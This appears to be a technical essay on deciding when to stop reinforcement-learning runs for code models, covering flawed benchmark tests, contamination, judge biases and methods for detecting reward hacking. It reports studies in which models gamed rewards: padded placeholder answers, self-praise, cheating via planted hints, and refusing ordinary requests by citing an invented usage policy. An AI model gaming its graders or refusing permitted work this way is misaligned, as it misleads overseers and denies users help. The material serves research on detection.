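Checking a new test against one correct solution can't show that it accepts every other correct solution. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

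In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. The tests for one problem required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The reference fix passes all these tests because they were written alongside it. Running the tests on several correct solutions by different people or models is a better safeguard than running them on the reference fix alone.

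A problem whose tests reject nearly every correct program wastes a place in the check, but it has little effect on the choice of checkpoint because its score stays close to zero throughout. A false-fail rate that changes during training does more harm. Preference optimization often alters style, and if the model starts choosing clearer names or a different structure, tests that require the old ones will fail more often. If 36% of programs are correct, no incorrect program passes, and the false-fail rate rises from 5% to 15%, the measured pass rate falls from 34.2% to 30.6%. A developer would then stop the run even though the model was still writing correct programs just as often. Reading a few dozen programs that newly fail is the quickest way to catch this.

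Contamination can let a model pass tests that would otherwise wrongly fail correct code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The pass rate on such a benchmark partly measures memory, and it may fall during preference training because the model has forgotten a parameter name.

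OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement. According to Rajan, OpenAI audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

### How a hidden test suite loses its value

Once a developer uses the hidden tests as the reward, those tests can no longer show whether training is working. Training makes every program that passes them more likely, including incorrect programs that the tests fail to catch, and the measured pass rate can rise for that reason alone. The tests may still make a good reward, perhaps a better one than before, but the developer needs a new set of problems and tests to check the results.

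Using the stronger test on only some programs has the same effect in a weaker form. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes runs in which the main reward came from a weak test that takes little compute, and a stronger test was run on a limited share of the programs. This suppressed cheating, including on Countdown-Code, when the stronger test went first to groups in which few programs passed the weak one, and training actively discouraged the programs it caught. The experiments trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters for only 40 steps, starting after cheating had appeared. The method looks useful for training, but it makes the stronger test part of the reward. Answer length also drifted in these runs, which showed up on separate held-out sets but not in the measures of cheating and correctness.

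Consulting the test suite too often makes it less reliable, even if no test results enter training. Suppose a developer tries 20 training settings that all give a true pass rate of 36%, but whose false-pass rates vary with a standard deviation of two points. Since 64% of the programs are wrong, the measured pass rates vary by about 1.3 points, and the best of the 20 will look about 2.4 points better than average. Unlike the lucky scores discussed earlier, this lead remains after a retest with fresh samples. It also remains on the final-report set if those tests were written in the same way, because they will miss the same mistakes. At least the final-report tests should therefore come from a different source, such as another team or another method of generating inputs.

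## When there are no tests to run

A maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter a software project, may reject a change that passes every test. The change might copy the same logic into five files, or add a function with nine parameters whose order is hard to remember. These problems don't affect what the program returns today, but they make the code harder to read and build on later.

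Security is only partly testable. A developer can test whether a login form resists a known attack, but passing that test doesn't show that the form resists attacks nobody thought to try. Nobody can write tests in advance for a vague request such as "clean up this module", because the request doesn't define a correct result.

### A flat pass rate can hide a decline

Suppose pass@1 stays at 46% from the fourth checkpoint to the eighth, while the share of passing changes that a maintainer would accept falls from 60% to 45%. The share of all attempts that pass and would be accepted then falls from 27.6% to 20.7%. The model has lost a quarter of its useful output, but its held-out pass rate hasn't changed. Something similar happened in the APPS experiment by Wen and colleagues, where correctness barely changed but the trained model's wrong programs became harder to read.

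The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, to measure what tests miss. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, which announced the first version, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued that correctness had become a minimum requirement and that the better question was whether a maintainer would merge the change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading in a later version. An agent works alone on one open issue in a real repository. Its change then has to pass held-out tests and meet a rubric, a list of criteria that a maintainer wrote for that issue. The rubric covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions.

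But such a benchmark is a coarse stopping signal and takes a lot of compute. The Main subset of version 1.1 has 100 tasks. Under the earlier variance assumptions for paired comparisons, eight attempts per task give a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the check would often miss a fall of less than five points. Each attempt is also a full agent run. The benchmark is more useful for comparing two or three final candidates, and a company can copy the method by asking its own maintainers to write rubrics for old issues. For frequent checks, or for requests without a maintainer's rubric, developers need a method that takes fewer resources.

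### Tests written by a model

When a request has a checkable output but comes without tests, a model can write the tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on every test. Trusted tests that come with the problem show which programs are correct. A generated test that accepts all the correct programs earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects even one correct program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

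Wrong tests do less harm than one might expect, because a wrong program rarely gives the same wrong answer that a wrong test demands. Let $p$ be the share of generated tests that are correct, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $w$ the chance that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes a share $p$ of the tests, and a wrong program passes $pa + (1-p)w$. The difference is

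$$\Delta = p(1-a) - (1-p)\,w$$

If $\Delta$ is positive and the tests are independent, enough of them will rank a correct program above a wrong one. In one of the CURE experiments, $a$ was 36.5% and $w$ was 9.1%, which makes $\Delta$ 0.49 when 80% of the tests are correct. When only 20% are correct, $\Delta$ falls to 0.05, and a reliable ranking takes about 80 times as many tests.

The method fails when a request is ambiguous and the programs and tests reflect the same misreading, which is most likely when the same model writes both. With $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.4$ and $w = 0.7$, $\Delta$ is −0.05, and adding tests makes the wrong program win more reliably.

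Generated tests have worked for code, at least as a training reward. Wang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter CURE model write tests, then used them to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps. Qwen improved about as much as it did when trained with labelled tests, although only 66% to 87% of the generated tests were correct, depending on the benchmark. But the CURE model had itself learned from labelled tests, and 150 steps may be too few for Qwen to start exploiting the errors in the generated ones.

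A held-out check needs more accurate tests than that, because it counts a program as correct only if it passes every test. If 85% of tests are correct and their errors are independent, only 7% of 16-test sets contain no wrong test, so nearly every correct program would fail. Someone has to remove the wrong tests first. Checking whether an expected output follows from the request usually takes less time than writing a test, but it may still be a lot of work. In Rajan's audit, most of the tests that a model wrote to repair real test suites failed on correct code. The developer should freeze the remaining tests before the run starts.

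### A stronger judge from another company

Generated tests can't measure readability or the quality of an explanation. For these, a developer can train against an inexpensive judge model and use a stronger one as the gold signal.

Yang, Guo and colleagues did this with medical and science questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). Each training question had a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge, GPT-4o mini, marked as met. Every 20 steps, both this judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token, so it is affordable for periodic checks but not for grading every training answer.

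On the medical questions, the scores that Claude and the training judge gave Qwen3-8B both rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points between its peak near step 200 and step 600.

When the training judge and Claude disagreed, the training judge was nearly always the one that accepted. At step 600 on the science questions, the training judge accepted 43.4% of the criteria while Claude rejected them, and Claude accepted only 0.1% that the training judge rejected. By then every science answer ran to the maximum length, and answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

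As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also propose removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. They remove the same criteria for every answer to a question so that the scores remain comparable. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then earns no reward when that criterion is missing. With about half the criteria removed, Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 2.0 points higher on the medical questions and 7.0 points higher on the science questions.

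The peak scores changed much less, from 31.2% to 31.5% and from 67.5% to 69.8%. The remedy therefore mainly reduces the loss from stopping late, and adds little for a developer who already stops at the peak. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, and none of the runs involved code.

### Whether a stronger judge can count as gold

The stronger judge is another language model with biases of its own, so a widening gap might only mean that two flawed judges disagree. Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed bias shifts a judge's curve by a constant, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Wahi likewise points out that a proxy that adds the same amount to every answer's true score still ranks the answers correctly.

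The reply is correct if the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score. But most known biases of judges depend on the answer, because judges reward or punish a trait such as length or a confident tone. Training changes how often that trait appears, so the average effect of the bias changes even if the judge's rule stays the same.

Suppose the stronger judge adds 10 points to any answer that ends by praising itself, and training raises the share of such answers from 5% to 85%. The bias then adds eight points to the average score. If true quality meanwhile falls by six points, the judge's score still rises by two, and the developer sees no reason to stop. Conversely, if a judge deducts 10 points for long answers and their share rises from 5% to 85%, the average score falls by eight points even if quality hasn't changed.

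Liu and colleagues found a case of the more dangerous error. In the runs described earlier, the scores from their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell. But when they trained the same model with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving a score, the gold scores rose to a very high level. The trained model had learned to refuse requests, citing a usage policy it had invented and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The gold judge gave these refusals high scores even though its instructions included a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

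It also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark that GPT-4.1 grades, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A developer tracking the gap between judges would have seen both scores rise.

How the judges were related partly explains the two studies' results. Liu and colleagues trained the small judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so the two probably shared weaknesses. The judges in *Rubric Dropout* came from different companies, and neither had learned from the other. But keeping the gold judge out of training is no guarantee, because GPT-4.1 hadn't taught the small judge either, although it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b.

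Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about fixed biases doesn't cover a bias whose effect changes with the model's answers, so it addresses only the weakest form of the objection. The answers are stronger evidence, because anyone can see that a page of placeholder lists is a bad answer. A growing gap between the two scores is a good reason to stop and read some answers, but both scores rising together is poor evidence that training is still helping. Using a judge from a third company makes a shared weakness less likely, and reading the highest-scoring answers is probably the best way to catch problems like the invented policies.

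### Signals from inside the models

Some methods look for a change in how a model represents its answers, without anyone judging them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from those numbers alone. Training penalizes any information in them that doesn't help predict which answer people preferred.

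They noticed that answers that exploited the reward had unusual lists. To measure this, they take the starting model's answers and calculate the average list $\bar{s}$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together. The squared distance of a new answer with list $s$ is

$$D^2 = (s-\bar{s})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\bar{s})$$

An answer counts as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would have a distance that large, assuming those answers follow a normal distribution. The share of outliers was low early in training and rose sharply later.

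Miao and colleagues used the outlier share to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model. On two sets of chat requests, GPT-4 judged the stopped model better than one trained with a KL penalty. That baseline is respectable because they chose the penalty's weight from eight values. The evidence covers only chat and summarization, and GPT-4 was the final judge, so the doubts about gold judges apply here too.

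The measure also needs InfoRM, because in an ordinary reward model's internal representation, outliers were scattered and didn't reliably match bad answers. Distance also shows only that an answer is different. If a code model started adding helpful type annotations, its programs might become outliers, while a program with an off-by-one error could look normal.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested their method on code in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. For each answer, they calculate the gradient, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. They calculate it only for a small set of added parameters in five layers, then compress it into a short vector called the fingerprint. An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups, and an expert (a strong language model in their experiments) reads 16 answers from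 the middle of each group to decide which group contains the cheating.

The coding problems came from APPS, with a hint planted in each prompt. An answer counted as cheating if it was correct with the right hint but failed when a wrong hint replaced it. The fingerprints reached an F1 score of about 80% (F1 combines the share of cheating answers that were flagged with the share of flagged answers that were cheating). A language model that read the reasoning reached only about 10%, because the reasoning usually looked plausible.

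Fingerprints could also help repair a run. Wang and colleagues took a checkpoint with 19.6% true accuracy on code, sampled new answers from it and discarded those whose fingerprints suggested cheating. Fine-tuning on the rest raised accuracy to 23.3%, whereas discarding answers at random before fine-tuning lowered it to 15.9%. Training on prompts without hints had reached 36.5%, so the repair recovered only part of the loss.

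These runs had a test-based reward and one planted loophole, so their answers fell into two clear types. The method sorted answers less accurately once more than 90% of those on the mathematics problems exploited the loophole, because its algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. A gradual loss of readability has no clear dividing line, so the method may find nothing useful there.

### Agents that search saved checkpoints

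Self-praise becomes an obvious problem only when someone compares answers from step 50 and step 500 and finds that nearly all the later ones contain it; in a single answer, it may look harmless. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that makes such comparisons. It gets the training prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, and looks for a trait that has become more common in late answers. It then counts how often the trait appears at different steps to narrow down when the increase began.

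To test such an agent, the researchers needed runs in which they knew when the hacking started. They planted a bias in each run by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen trait, such as self-praise or particular words. They defined the start of hacking as the step where the biased and clean rewards had clearly separated and the trait had become common among high-scoring answers.

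The best version of the agent estimated when the hacking began with an average error of 20 steps over six runs. Most of that error came from one run in which the hacking spread slowly and its start was itself uncertain by 142 steps. General-purpose coding agents also detected the hacking in every run, but one put the start at step 158 when it was at step 460. Monitors that looked at one step at a time failed to detect the hacking in three of the six runs.

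The model exploited a trait sooner if answers with that trait tended to be good early in training. On one dataset, answers with the favored words were slightly more likely than others to be good, and the model was exploiting that bias by step 116. Answers with self-praise tended to be worse, and the model didn't exploit self-praise until step 478. If code models behave the same way, long comments would be an early risk, since careful programs often have them.

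The researchers tested the agent on instruction-following and health questions, with no code. Every run in the comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The planted traits were also easy to count. An agent could plausibly track countable traits in code, such as duplicated blocks or error handlers that silently ignore every error, but confusing interfaces would be much harder to count.

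Quality may keep improving for a while as a bad habit spreads, or it may have peaked earlier for another reason, so the start of the habit isn't necessarily the best place to stop. The agent's result is most useful for helping the developer choose which checkpoints to examine closely.

### Expert review with enough time

Experienced programmers can judge the qualities that tests miss, but they need more time than reviewers usually get. The students misled in Wen and colleagues' experiment had only ten minutes per program, though the experiment didn't test whether longer reviews would have helped.

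Careful review is slow and its results are noisy. If two reviewers each spend 45 minutes on a pair of changes, one from an early checkpoint and one from a late checkpoint, 100 pairs take 150 hours. If the reviewers' verdicts are combined into one choice per pair, the share preferring the late checkpoint has a standard error of about five points, so only a result of about 60% or more, or 40% or less, would be convincing. A developer has time to do this for only two or three checkpoints, perhaps the one with the highest pass@1 and one or two that score well on a faster measure.

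Experts disagree about taste, as the ratings of the two Fibonacci programs showed, so it helps to ask reviewers a specific question such as "Would you merge this?" instead of "Which is better?" To compare maintainability, the developer can ask reviewers to add a small feature to each version and record how long it takes and what breaks. Different people should work on the two versions, because adding the same feature a second time is easier.

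### Validating a substitute

A developer can check a substitute on problems that do have tests. This requires a few finished runs with saved checkpoints. The developer scores every checkpoint with the substitute, without using the test results, and applies the usual stopping rule. The pass rates then show how good the chosen checkpoint was.

To judge a substitute for the tests, the loss in pass@1 is a better measure than the number of steps between the checkpoint chosen with it and the one chosen with the tests. In the earlier invented run with eight checkpoints, pass@1 peaked at 46.9% at the fifth. Choosing the fourth instead would lose 0.9 points, barely more than noise, while choosing the seventh would lose 5.3 points.

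One success is weak evidence, because three of those eight checkpoints were within 0.9 points of the best and a random choice would have done that well 38% of the time. Three successes in three similar runs would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The runs must also include some that declined, because a substitute that always favors more training looks perfect on runs that keep improving. If the substitute has a threshold, such as an outlier share that triggers a stop, the developer should set it on different runs from those used for validation.

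CURE's training experiment comes closest to this kind of validation. It compared generated tests with labelled ones on the same task, but it measured the trained models' accuracy, not when each set of tests would have stopped the run.

Trusting the substitute on requests without tests also requires assuming that its average error changes no more between checkpoints on those requests than it did on the tested problems. A constant error is harmless, as with test suites. But training could easily produce answers that the substitute overrates only where no tests exist, because a judge can often spot a broken program but may have little to go on except tone when the request is for an explanation.

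The assumption is reasonable for similar work that lacks tests, such as functions that depend on a company's private systems. It is much weaker for qualities other than correctness. Readability may keep improving after correctness peaks, so a good measure of readability should sometimes lead to a different checkpoint than the pass rate does. Agreement with the pass rate might only mean that the judge is rating correctness, whatever it is asked to rate.

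For readability or interface design, the developer has to validate the substitute measure against expert judgments instead of tests. Experts could compare three or four checkpoints from one finished run, and the developer could then check whether the substitute ranks them in the same order. If that costs too much, an earlier checkpoint is safer.
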